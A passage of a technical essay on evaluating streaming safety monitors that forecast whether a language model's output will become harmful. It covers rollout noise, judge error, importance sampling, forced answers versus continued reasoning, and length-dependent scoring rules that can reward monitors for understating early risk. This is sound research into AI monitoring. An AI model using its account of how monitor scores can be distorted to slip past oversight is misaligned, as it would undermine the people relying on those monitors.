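Huang and colleagues report a "Brier score" of this second kind. They don't give its noise floor, but one can be worked out from another of their experiments. For Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF data set, cut after ten tokens, they compared estimates from smaller numbers of rollouts with estimates from 128. If each smaller sample is part of the 128, the expected squared difference is C(1 − C)(1/N − 1/128). Dividing the squared errors they report by (1/N − 1/128) gives the average of C(1 − C).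 The last column shows the typical error against the true risk, calculated from that average.

| Rollouts | Reported error against 128 rollouts | Implied average of C(1 − C) | Implied error against the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1014 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 16 | 0.0711 | 0.092 | 0.074 |
| 32 | 0.0460 | 0.090 | 0.053 |
| 64 | 0.0254 | 0.083 | 0.037 |

The implied average is nearly the same in every row, as it should be for the same set of prefixes. If we instead assumed that the smaller samples were separate from the 128 rollouts, the implied average would fall from 0.077 in the first row to 0.028 in the last, so the assumption of overlapping samples looks right. The overlap also makes the larger samples seem more accurate than they are. At 64 rollouts, the reported error is about a third too low.

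If the variance of a single outcome, p(1 − p), averages about 0.088, the noise floor for 16 rollouts is about 0.0055 (0.088 / 16). In the same setting, Huang and colleagues' monitor had a mean squared error of 0.0141. Subtracting the noise floor leaves 0.0086 of real forecast error, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 9 percentage points. Measured against single outcomes, the same forecasts would have a mean squared error of about 0.097 (0.0086 + 0.088).

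Converting to the ordinary scale shrinks the ratios between monitors' scores. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.1151 in this test, about eight times as much as Huang and colleagues' monitor. On the ordinary scale it would score about 0.198, only twice as much as their monitor. The difference is 0.101 on either scale, so differences are safer to quote than percentage reductions.

This floor applies only to one model, one data set and one prefix length. On Gemma2-9B's answers, Huang and colleagues' monitor scored 0.0043, below the floor for Qwen3-8B, presumably because Gemma's outcomes were less uncertain. An evaluator who has the individual verdicts can estimate the floor directly instead of inferring it from a table. For each prefix, D(1 − D)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the floor, and subtracting it from the squared error leaves an unbiased estimate of (C − p)². Two rollouts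 per prefix are enough if there are many prefixes to average over. Rollout noise affects the ECE less, because it mostly cancels when each bin holds many prefixes.

### What an imperfect judge adds

More rollouts don't help if the judge mislabels them. Huang and colleagues tested CalibEval on 1,000 responses, half of them harmful according to the data set's labels. It flagged 94.4% of the harmful responses (its true positive rate) and 5.8% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). If those rates hold for every completion, a true risk of C appears as

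0.944C + 0.058(1 − C) = 0.058 + 0.886C.

A risk of 50% hardly changes, but a risk of 1% appears as 6.7% and a risk of 0.1% as 5.9%, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. The operator in the earlier example, who sends any answer above 0.5% to a second check, would end up sending every answer. A monitor trained on these targets would learn the inflated numbers, and it would appear perfectly calibrated when tested with the same judge.

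General-purpose models did worse as judges in this comparison. GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the harmless responses, which would make a true risk of 1% look like 42%. Some of those flags may reflect a stricter definition of harm than the one used to label the data set. "Judge error" here means disagreement with whichever labels the evaluator trusts more.

Mislabeling also makes outcomes look less certain than they are. Even if each prefix in the sampling experiment were certain to lead to harm or certain to lead to safety, random errors at CalibEval's rates would produce an average C(1 − C) of at least 0.053, about 60% of the 0.088 that the table implies. Much of the apparent uncertainty could therefore come from the judge, assuming its errors are independent across completions. A judge that misclassifies a whole topic would mislabel all the completions of a prefix in the same way, which would shift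 the estimate without adding spread.

The obvious correction is to solve the equation for C by subtracting 0.058 from the harmful share and dividing the result by 0.886. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a bias correction from the judge's two accuracy rates, estimated on a sample that people have also labeled. Its confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the test sample and the labeled sample.

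This correction works better for averages than for single prefixes. If none of 16 completions is flagged, the corrected risk is −6.5%, and replacing negative values with zero brings back some of the bias. Even for averages, the correction is imprecise when harm is rare. CalibEval's false positive rate is estimated from 500 harmless responses and has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. A corrected estimate of 1% therefore has a 95% interval from about −1% to 3%, even with unlimited rollouts. Reducing the corrected estimate's standard error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 70,000 labeled harmless responses.

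The error rates may also differ from one kind of text to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that evaluators need to justify using one set of error rates for several models, and that a modest leftover bias can reverse a close comparison. The same problem can arise when comparing prefixes from a single model. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless completions after ordinary prefixes and 15% after prefixes about drugs or weapons. Subtracting 5.8% from both groups' flag rates makes the estimated risk too low for the first group and too high for the second. A monitor that overreacts to sensitive topics would then seem better calibrated than it is.

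### Risks too small for plain rollouts

If a prefix has a 0.1% risk, 16 rollouts will contain no harmful completion 98% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling* for such cases. The evaluator samples from an altered model that produces harm more often, then weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model writes a harmful completion with probability 0.001 and the altered model does so with probability 0.1. Each harmful completion then counts as 0.01 instead of 1. Sixteen rollouts from the altered model include at least one harmful completion 81% of the time, and the estimate still averages 0.001.

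In this simple case, where every harmful completion has the same weight, the variance falls by a factor of about 110. Over hundreds of tokens, the weights can vary enormously, and a few outputs may then dominate the estimate. The paper's experiments cover only single-turn queries to models that don't reason before answering, though the paper shows how to extend the formula to reasoning models. Importance sampling also doesn't correct for false positives, which would outnumber true positives when the risk is 0.1%.

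Exact calculation avoids sampling noise, at least over a short stretch of text. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* builds a tree of likely next tokens down to a fixed depth, has a judge label the leaves, and works backwards, giving each node the weighted average of its children's risks. The earlier calculation for the locked-car opening was one step of this kind. The result is exact only for the bounded tree, which grows quickly with depth. With two options per token, it has more than a billion leaves after 30 tokens.

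*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes an algorithm that first explores the branches that look most harmful. When a partial output is harmful, the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total and expands it no further. The total can only rise, so it is a valid lower bound on the risk whenever the search stops. A high bound shows that a prefix is dangerous, but a low bound may only mean that the search missed the harmful branches.

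### Continued reasoning and forced answers

When a prefix ends partway through a reasoning model's chain of thought, the evaluator can either let the model continue reasoning until it answers on its own or cut the reasoning short and force an answer immediately. Letting it continue estimates C, while forcing an answer estimates the risk of answering at that point, a different probability that matters mainly to an operator who plans to cut the reasoning there.

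Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compared immediate forced answers with answers reached after further reasoning on mathematics problems. At 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence claiming there was an error and giving a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. An evaluator who relied on forced answers would estimate a 68% chance of a wrong final answer, when the actual chance was about 6%.

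The gap is usually smaller without such interference. Zhou and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of 379 points where the forced answer was correct, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. They also prove that the gap between the two probabilities equals the expected change in the forced answer's accuracy over the rest of the chain. The two probabilities therefore agree throughout the chain only if further reasoning is never expected to change that accuracy. Unlike the probability based on continuations, the one based on forced answers need not be a martingale.

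Forced answers are especially misleading early in a chain of thought. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) points out that a chain may need a step that the model almost always takes, but takes late. Answers forced before that step are mostly wrong, even though the final answer is nearly certain to be right. Similarly, if a model tends to draft a dangerous answer and then reliably checks it against a safety policy, forcing an answer before the check would greatly overstate the risk.

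The choice between forced answers and full continuations also affects which parts of a chain seem important. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 of each at every sentence. Sentences that carried out calculations changed the answer most when measured with forced answers, but planning and expressions of doubt mattered more when measured with full continuations.

Several safety experiments use forced answers. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) removed sentences one at a time from the end of a chain of thought and generated a new response after each cut. The label for a ten-sentence prefix therefore records what the model answered after ten sentences of thinking. They also tested whether a monitor could predict the response at a point later in the chain, which is closer to forecasting C.

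In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) cut reasoning chains at fractions of their length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. The responses mostly agreed on whether to refuse, even after 20% of the thinking, and they concluded that later thinking rarely changes the decision. If the cut forced an immediate answer, as it did in their test of different thinking budgets, this agreement is weaker evidence for that conclusion, because a model might refuse all eight times when forced to answer and still comply after thinking longer. Ruling this out would require sampling continuations in which the model keeps thinking from the same cut.

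### More prompts or more rollouts?

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,600 completions. They could buy 16 rollouts for each of 100 prompts, or one rollout for each of 1,600. (Assume one prefix per prompt.) To check whether forecasts near 20% match the frequency of harm, the evaluator averages the outcomes over all the prefixes with such forecasts. With m prompts and N rollouts each, the variance of that average is

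(B + W/N)/m,

where B is the variance of the true risk between prefixes and W is the average of C(1 − C). If the true risks average 20% and have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error is 1.8 points with 100 prompts and 1.0 with 1,600. For a fixed number of completions, one rollout per prompt is always best for this purpose, because repeated rollouts do nothing to reduce B.

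Real outcomes cluster by prompt. Zhou and colleagues generated eight chains for each of 367 problems and counted the chains that reached a correct answer early and then lost it. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these cases, and the counts per problem varied 2.6 times as much as they would if every problem had the same rate. The 2,936 chains therefore estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 1,130 chains from different problems would.

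Repeated rollouts make more sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs as much as k rollouts, the variance for a given budget is lowest near N = √(kW/B) rollouts. In this example, N is two or three when a prompt costs the same as one rollout, and about 17 when an expert has to write each prompt and it costs as much as 50 rollouts. Whatever prompts cost, separating forecast error from the noise floor takes at least two rollouts per prefix.

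Answering a question about a single prefix takes many more rollouts. Estimating a 20% risk to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 continuations per sentence over 20 chains averaging 144 sentences, roughly 290,000 completions in total.

Sampling noise also makes it difficult to track how one output's risk changes from prefix to prefix. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses continuations to estimate how the probabilities of all possible final answers shift along a chain of thought, and adds up the shifts to measure how much the reasoning moved. Even if the risk stayed at exactly 20%, two successive estimates from 16 fresh rollouts each would differ by about 11 percentage points on average because of sampling noise.

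The case for training on more prompts, rather than more completions per prompt, is stronger than common practice suggests. A monitor learns the right probability even from single outcomes, as in label copying, if it sees enough of them. Huang and colleagues chose 16 rollouts because using 32 improved the estimates only modestly. The safe-or-unsafe decision differed from the one based on 128 rollouts for 3.6% of prefixes with 16 rollouts and 2.8% with 32. But this compares the targets, not monitors trained on them, so it doesn't show whether 16 completions for each of their 3,000 training prompts work better than one completion for each of 48,000 prompts, if that many were available.

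When Kavumba and colleagues compared trained monitors, using 32 rollouts from two models instead of 16 from four slightly lowered the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on finished responses, from 81.9 to 81.1. This comparison changed the mix of generators as well as the number of rollouts. The score stayed at 81.9 when they labeled only about every eighth token. Neighboring prefixes share almost all their text and usually have similar risks, so rollouts at every token of one answer add much less information than rollouts for new prompts.

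## How should forecasts be compared across positions and lengths?

Checking a monitor's calibration at token 50 doesn't show whether its forecasts are calibrated at token 10 or token 500. Live win probabilities in sports raise the same difficulty, because one game produces hundreds of forecasts and a single result. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (Yeh, Rice and Dubin, 2020) presents a way to check such forecasts over a whole game, and applies it to the home-win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during professional basketball games.

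### A reliability diagram for every moment

Yeh and colleagues measure time as the share of the game played and draw a separate reliability diagram at each time. With the 1,213 games they evaluated, the procedure at halftime is as follows:

1. Sort the games by forecast and divide them into ten bins of equal count, about 121 games each. Bins of equal width would work badly late in a game, when most forecasts are close to 0 or 1.
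2. For each bin, find the median forecast and the share of games that the home team won.
3. Put a confidence interval around that share. The authors use the Wilson interval, which behaves well near 0 and 1, and widen it to allow for the fact that they are checking ten bins at once.
4. See whether the interval contains the median forecast.

Repeating this at every time and joining the upper ends of the intervals gives one surface over time and forecast, and joining the lower ends gives another. The forecasts pass if the plane where frequency equals forecast lies between the two surfaces.

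Surfaces are hard to read, but a plot with two lines can summarize them. At each time, the first line shows the smallest value, across the ten bins, of the interval's upper end minus the median forecast. If this line drops below zero, the forecasts in at least one bin are too high. The second line shows the largest value of the interval's lower end minus the median forecast, and it rises above zero if the forecasts in at least one bin are too low.

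The correction in the third step accounts for testing ten bins at a single point in the game, but not for repeating the test at many points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore has about a 5% chance of failing at any given point and a higher chance of failing at least once during the game. The intervals are also wide. With 121 games in a bin, a forecast of 50% passes if the home team won between 37% and 63% of them.

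Wide intervals are a bigger problem when harms are rare. If a bin of 121 outputs contains no harmful ones, its interval reaches up to 6%, so an evaluator cannot use the diagram to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 5%. Yeh and colleagues also remove forecasts below 0.5% or above 99.5% from the diagrams and check them separately. ESPN's forecast fell below 0.5% at some point in 343 games, and the home team won one of them. For a monitor of ordinary traffic, most forecasts might be below 0.5%, so an evaluator would have to keep them and use far larger bins.

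### The value of a cheap baseline

ESPN's forecasts were broadly calibrated throughout the game, but so was a constant forecast of 59.3%, the home teams' winning rate over the previous decade. To find out how much ESPN's forecasts added, Yeh and colleagues compared the forecasts' Brier scores with those of several simple models fitted to the previous season's games. Early in the game, ESPN's forecasts clearly beat a regression on the score difference alone, but the two were indistinguishable near the end.

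Until the last moments of the game, ESPN's forecasts generally had worse Brier scores than a logistic regression that was fitted separately at each time and used only the score difference and the teams' relative strength. The difference was not statistically significant at any single time, or in a test that adds up the squared differences over the whole game.

This result reflects less badly on ESPN than it may seem, because the baseline regression used ESPN's own pregame forecast to measure team strength. The test is also conservative. The variance of a score difference depends on p(1 − p), where p is the unknown true probability, and the test uses the largest possible value of p(1 − p), which is 1/4. This makes little difference in an even game. At a risk of 1%, however, the true value is about 0.01, and the interval would be five times as wide as necessary.

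The comparison is still a good model for tests of monitors. At every position, a monitor should be compared with a baseline that takes little compute, such as a regression on the length so far and the risk estimated from the prompt alone. The prompt's risk corresponds to team strength, and the length captures what an observer could learn from the fact that the model is still writing. If a monitor that reads the text doesn't beat this baseline at token 100, there is no evidence that reading the first 100 tokens helped.

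Another way to remove the effect of length is to compare only prefixes of the same length. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) did this in *Settle* for a model they trained to stop reasoning once its answer had settled. Among prefixes of the same length, the trained model's stopping score predicted whether a correct answer would persist, while the original model's score was near chance.

### Outputs that end at different times

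Yeh and colleagues removed overtime from the games that had it, slightly less than 10% of the total, so every game in their data lasts 48 minutes. But model outputs vary in length, and their length often depends on the outcome.

Suppose 90 of 100 responses are 50-token refusals and the other 10 are 1,000-token harmful answers. The base rate per response is 10%. The refusals contain 4,500 tokens and the harmful answers contain 10,000. If an evaluator pools all the prefixes, one per token, 69% of them belong to harmful answers. A monitor that always outputs 69% would have a pooled ECE of zero, although its forecast at the first token is nearly seven times the true risk.

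A monitor that only counts tokens could output 10% for the first 50 tokens and 100% after that. It would be perfectly calibrated at every position, because every output that continues past token 50 is harmful. Its AUROC on the pooled prefixes would be 0.975. Yet during the first 50 tokens, when a warning would be most useful, it would give harmful answers and refusals the same forecast.

Real outputs vary in length. Suppose that out of 1,000 responses, 600 are refusals of 50 tokens, 300 are harmless answers of 1,000 tokens and 100 are harmful answers of 1,000 tokens. The risk is 10% at the start and 25% for any output that gets past token 50. A monitor that only counts tokens and forecasts these risks has a Brier score of 0.09 at the first token and 0.1875 at token 200. Its score gets worse even though its later forecast uses more information, namely that the output is not one of the short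 refusals.

This is consistent with the rule that extra information improves an ideal forecaster's expected score. The rule assumes the same set of cases, and here the easy cases have finished and are no longer counted. If the 600 finished refusals stay in the average with an error of zero, the score at token 200 is 0.075, an improvement on 0.09. A Brier score for the outputs still running therefore means little without the baseline's score on the same outputs.

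Medical statisticians face the same problem of a shrinking group when they update a patient's prognosis. One standard method is to choose *landmark times*, such as one and two years after surgery. At each landmark, they evaluate forecasts based only on what was known by then, and only for patients who are still under observation and have not yet had the event. For a monitor, the landmarks could be tokens 10, 50, 200 and 800.

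The requirement that the event has not yet happened is also useful for text. Some outputs already contain harmful passages by token 200, and a high score on those is detection, not forecasting. An evaluator measuring early warning can exclude those outputs at that landmark if the judge can label prefixes as well as finished outputs.

An output cut off by a server fault is like a patient who drops out of a medical study before the outcome is known. Statisticians call such cases *censored*. The usual remedy is to score forecasts of whether the event happens by a fixed horizon, giving more weight to cases whose outcome is known. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) derives this method from the ordinary Brier score. If faults cut off a random 20% of outputs, each of the others counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. If longer outputs are cut off more often, the weights have to rise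 with length.

Weighting cannot help if every output stops at the same point. Huang and colleagues capped their rollouts at 512 tokens, so their target is harm within 512 tokens.

### Tokens so far, or share of the final length?

The share of the game played is a sensible measure of time in basketball because the length of regulation time is known in advance. A monitor can't use the same measure while an output is unfinished, because the output's final length isn't known yet. At token 40 in the first length example, the monitor may have read 80% of a refusal or 4% of a harmful answer.

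Plotting forecasts against the share of the final length keeps the base rate at 10% throughout, because every output contributes exactly one forecast at each point. But the graph can be misleading. When 10% of the text is complete, the refusals are at token 5 and the harmful answers are at token 100, so the token counter outputs 10% for every refusal and 100% for every harmful answer. This gives it a perfect AUROC with nine-tenths of each output unwritten. It also looks miscalibrated on this graph, because none of the outputs given a 10% risk at that point is harmful.

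Both errors occur because the evaluator uses an output's ending to select which forecasts to test. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) cites a condition from the statistician Philip Dawid, who required that the decision to include a forecast in a test depend only on information available before the outcome. Including the five-token prefix of a refusal because the refusal will end at token 50 violates this condition.

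Position can safely be expressed as a share of the final length when describing finished outputs. Brown and colleagues found that 87.8% of one small model's reasoning traces on a mathematics test reached a correct answer early and kept it. In those traces, the answer first appeared at a median of 21.1% of the full length. This is a fair measure of how much later text might have been unnecessary, but no system could follow an instruction to stop at 21%, because the final length is unknown until the output is finished.

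Other axes use only what is known when the forecast is made, such as the number of tokens or sentences so far or the share of the token limit used. An evaluator can also use events in the text, such as the end of the chain of thought and the start of the final answer. Token counts are the simplest choice, but token 200 may fall in the middle of one answer and on the last line of another. Few outputs reach late positions, so a graph should show how many are still running at each position and how many of those end in harm.

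### Many forecasts, one outcome

The 14,500 prefixes in the first length example come from only 100 outputs. Treating the prefixes as independent would give the pooled share of 69% a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The correct standard error is about 7 points, because one more harmful answer in the sample would move the share by more than 2 points.

The usual solution is to resample whole outputs. The analyst draws outputs at random with replacement, keeps all the prefixes of each, recomputes the calibration surface or score, and repeats this thousands of times. If the test contains several outputs for each prompt, the analyst should draw prompts instead and keep all the outputs for each. Brown and colleagues averaged all the samples for each mathematics problem, then resampled whole problems 20,000 times.

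Resampling can also correct for checking many positions. For each resample, the analyst records the largest gap at any position between the new curve and the original, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these gaps sets the width of a band around the whole curve. This band is usually narrower than one that treats hundreds of positions as separate tests, because errors at neighboring positions are correlated.

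### Averaging a score over the text

To compare two monitors by a single number each, a developer can average the Brier score over positions, as long as the weights don't depend on how the output ends. Let C be the conditional risk at some position, p the forecast and w the weight. If w is fixed in advance, or depends only on the prefix, it multiplies the squared error by the same amount whatever the outcome, so the best forecast is still p = C. This holds at every position, so forecasting the true risk is also the best policy for the total score.

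This fails if the weight depends on the outcome. Let the average weight be w₁ when the output turns out harmful and w₀ when it turns out harmless. The best forecast is then

p = Cw₁ / (Cw₁ + (1 − C)w₀),

which equals C only if the two weights are the same (or C is 0 or 1). Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the general rule: multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, and the best forecast becomes proportional to the weight times the true probability.

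Averaging the Brier score over each output's own length, and then over outputs, breaks this rule, even though it is a natural way to make every output count equally. In the first length example, each early forecast has a weight of 1/50 if the output is a refusal and 1/1,000 if it is a harmful answer. The forecast with the best expected score for the first 50 tokens is then 0.55%, although the true risk is 10%. The token counter would improve its score from 0.013 to 0.005 by changing its early forecasts to 0.55%. An evaluator who selected monitors by this score would favor those that understate the risk at the start.

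Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the same flaw in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a site where volunteers forecast world events. In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster who knows this gets the best expected score by reporting 74%. The distortion is upward because the question ends early when the answer is "yes", whereas short refusals distort forecasts downward because the outputs that end early are harmless.

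One correction is to divide the score by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting site, describes the same solution. If a question resolves early, the forecaster's score counts as zero from then until the scheduled closing date. Metaculus explains that every day must have the same weight, or at least the weights must "be decided in advance".

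The token limit can serve as the scheduled closing date for a model's output. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and each output's total error is divided by 1,000, the token counter scores 0.0045 with its honest forecasts and 0.0049 with the lowered ones, so the honest forecasts again have the lower error. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole test set would rank the monitors the same way, because that divisor is also the same for every monitor. With either divisor, long outputs still have most of the influence on the score. Of the 14,500 forecasts in the example, 9,500 come after token 50, when the outcome is no longer in doubt.

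Evaluators can also make the weights depend on how an output ends by aligning harmful outputs at the token where harm begins and scoring the forecasts made 20 tokens earlier. Harmless outputs have no such token, so they are excluded, which again favors a monitor that always predicts harm. Lerch and colleagues show how selecting cases by outcome can mislead. They simulated a good forecaster of a continuous quantity and a biased one who added a large constant to the same forecasts. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the biased one. Among the largest 5% of observed values, the biased forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

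Once the weights are fixed, each output gives one number per monitor, so ordinary methods for comparing forecasters apply. A company with several monitors and a steady supply of newly judged outputs could use the method in *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The method keeps a list of forecasters that contains the best ones with a stated confidence, however often the analyst checks the results.

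### Set positions and extra weight for early forecasts

A simpler option is to score forecasts only at a few positions chosen in advance. *Kairosis* (2024), a study of how to combine forecasts that change over time, uses three equally spaced times as early, middle and late. Metaculus offers "spot" scores, which use only the forecast at one specified time. With only a few positions, an evaluator can show the baseline, the number of outputs and the uncertainty for each. However, if the positions are tokens 50 and 200, the scores don't distinguish a monitor that reacts at token 60 from one that reacts at token 190.

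*Kairosis* also reports an average whose weights fall steadily with time, so that early forecasts count more. The weights can change which monitor scores better. Suppose monitor A has Brier scores of 0.070, 0.065 and 0.060 at the three positions, and monitor B has 0.085, 0.060 and 0.030. With equal weights, B has the lower (better) average, 0.058 against A's 0.065. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, A has the lower average, 0.0667 against B's 0.0675. Both averages are proper, so neither monitor could gain by exaggerating its early forecasts. The choice between the two averages depends on how much the operator values early warnings.

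To weight each forecast by the amount of text an early stop would prevent, one can use the expected number of remaining tokens, if a separate model estimates it from the prefix. The actual number is not a valid weight because it depends on how the output ends.

*Kairosis* converts each score to a skill score before averaging over time, which is not strictly proper unless the reference forecast is 50%. The distortion can be large when harms are rare. If the reference forecast is a 10% base rate, its squared error is 0.81 for a harmful output and 0.01 for a harmless one. Dividing each output's score by the reference's error on that output gives harmless outputs 81 times the weight of harmful ones, so when the true risk is 10%, the forecast with the best expected score is 0.14%. Evaluators should therefore average the Brier scores over all outputs before dividing by the reference forecast's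 average.

### Letting monitors bet against each other

An average score ignores the order of the forecasts. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) gives an example with two forecasters of a basketball game, Bob and Alice. Bob's probabilities of a home win at the start of the four quarters are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%. Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and both forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.145 because they used the same four numbers. But when Bob moved to 50%, and later to 80%, Alice was already there.

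Beuoy's alternative is a betting contest. Each forecaster starts with $50 and sizes bets by the *Kelly criterion*, which maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth. At every update, a formula finds the odds at which both want to bet the same amount. The first bet is made at a probability of 65%, halfway between their forecasts. When Bob lowers his forecast to 50%, the bet he made at 65% loses value. By the end he has lost $9.45 to Alice.

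This approach avoids some of the difficulties with length. The bettors trade only when at least one forecast changes, so 900 tokens with no change in either forecast don't affect the result. The evaluator doesn't have to choose weights or decide how to treat outputs that end early. If each monitor makes just one forecast, the logarithm of the ratio of their final bankrolls equals the difference between their log scores. A monitor that assigns zero probability of harm to an output that turns out harmful therefore goes bankrupt, and its log score would be infinite.

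Beuoy tested the method on simulated games won by the first side to reach 100 points with a two-point lead. Each test measured how often a method ranked a correct forecasting model above an incorrect one after a single game.

| Correct model | Incorrect model | Betting | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning each point | 53% chance | 55.1% | 49.9% |
| 53% chance of winning each point | 50% chance | 76.3% | 80.5% |
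| 50% chance of winning each point | Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 80.2% |
| 50% chance of winning each point | Drifts at random | 74.4% | 58.3% |

Betting was much better than the averages at identifying models whose forecasts moved without good reason, but it did worse in one of the two tests with a steady error. Its advantage grew when winnings carried over to the next game. After 50 games, betting was more accurate than the averages in 61 of 110 pairings of a correct and an incorrect model, equally accurate in 47 and less accurate in 2.

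Relying on betting alone has drawbacks. When two forecasters agree, their outstanding bets cancel, and later bets have no effect as long as they keep agreeing. So Alice would have won the same $9.45 if the home team had lost. Beuoy presents being able to evaluate forecasters before the outcome as an advantage, and it could save on judging costs. But if two monitors both overestimate the risk of harm from chemistry questions, the contest rewards whichever one raises its forecast first.

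The final bankroll is also not a strictly proper score. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and a rival monitor forecasts 10% now and 20% at the next update. A monitor that forecasts 20% both times turns $50 into $50.98. If it forecasts 18.6% first and then 20%, it ends with $51.00, because the smaller first forecast gets it better odds. This two-cent incentive to understate the risk is trivial, but the result also depends on the rival, so the bankroll cannot measure how well calibrated either monitor is. To measure calibration, the evaluator still has to compare forecasts with the judge's labels.

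## Are successive forecasts revised as a calibrated forecaster would revise them?

An evaluator can detect some miscalibration from a monitor's forecasts before a judge has labeled any outputs. If scores of 40% usually fall to about 20% one sentence later, the monitor should have given a lower score initially.

### Why revisions should average zero

Let Y be 1 if the finished output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The conditional risk C_t is the expected value of Y given the first t tokens. By the law of total expectation, averaging the risk over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives back the current risk, as it did for the locked-car opening:

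E[C_{t+1} | first t tokens] = E[ E[Y | first t+1 tokens] | first t tokens ] = E[Y | first t tokens] = C_t.

The revision C_{t+1} − C_t therefore averages zero, both overall and within any group of prefixes that an analyst selects using only the text up to token t, such as prefixes about chemistry or prefixes whose risk has just risen. In symbols, E[f × (C_{t+1} − C_t)] = 0 for any weight f that depends only on the first t tokens, and each choice of f gives a different test.

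A monitor uses only some of the available information, but its forecasts should still form a martingale if each one uses all the information behind the earlier ones. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, call a sequence *auto-calibrated* if each forecast equals the probability of the outcome given all the forecasts so far. They prove that this holds exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a martingale. A monitor can be auto-calibrated even if it always ignores some evidence, but not if it uses a piece of evidence and later drops it.

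### A monitor that reads only the latest chunk

A monitor can be calibrated at every position without revising its forecasts as a calibrated forecaster would. Suppose answers arrive in chunks and 10% of answers end in harm. Each chunk of a harmful answer has an 80% chance of containing a warning sign, and each chunk of a harmless answer has a 13.3% chance, independently of the other chunks. A monitor that reads only the latest chunk outputs 0.40 if the chunk contains a sign and 0.025 if it doesn't. This monitor is calibrated at every position. For example, 40% of the answers given 0.40 after the seventh chunk end in harm.

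The monitor's revisions are nevertheless easy to predict. After a forecast of 0.40, the next chunk contains the sign 40% of the time, so the next forecast averages 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.025 = 0.175. After a forecast of 0.025, the next one averages 0.081. A monitor that used both chunks would output 0.80 after two signs and 0.133 after one sign and one clean chunk. Starting from 0.40, its next forecast would average 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.40, so its average revision would be zero, as it should be.

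Some monitors have the memory needed to revise their forecasts as a calibrated forecaster would. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activations and can report a score only once every few tokens. In the versions that process text as a sequence, the monitor's internal state still updates at every token, so each score can draw on the whole prefix. This makes coherent revisions possible, but the monitor has to learn the right weights.

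### Movement and uncertainty

For two successive forecasts p and p′, call (p′ − p)² the *movement* and p(1 − p) the *uncertainty*. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 depends only on the current forecast, and p − p′ averages zero if the forecasts are a martingale, so their product also averages zero. Summed over all steps, the expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this identity into a test.

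If a calibrated forecast starts at 0.10 and ends at the outcome, its uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls from 0.09 to zero, so its total movement, the sum of its squared changes, should average 0.09. Yu and colleagues describe a monitor's checks as stopping times, meaning moments chosen using only the text so far, and this average is the same for any such schedule, however frequent the checks. If the score alternates between 0.1 and 0.3 for ten steps, each step adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.40, but the forecast is no more certain than when it started.

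One such output is weak evidence of a fault. For a coherent monitor, movement is never negative and should average 0.09, so at most 0.09/0.40 = 22.5% of outputs can have a total movement of 0.40 or more. Rejecting coherence at the 5% level from a single output would require movement above 1.8, or above 1.64 by a sharper bound that Augenblick and Rabin derive. With many independent outputs, an evaluator can compare the average excess movement with its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin suggest this test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. About 33 finished outputs should reach that total at a base rate of 10%, but about 3,000 are needed at a base rate of 0.1%.

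The 2019 version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper applies the test to three sets of forecasts and reports the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty, which should be 1. The ratio was 1.20 for 3,408 people forecasting world events and 1.046 for odds on the betting exchange Betfair. It was 0.931 for the baseball site FanGraphs, whose algorithm looks up how often teams in similar situations have won. Augenblick and Rabin point out that such an algorithm can be well calibrated and still have a ratio other than 1, because it may use a fact about the game at one moment and ignore it later.

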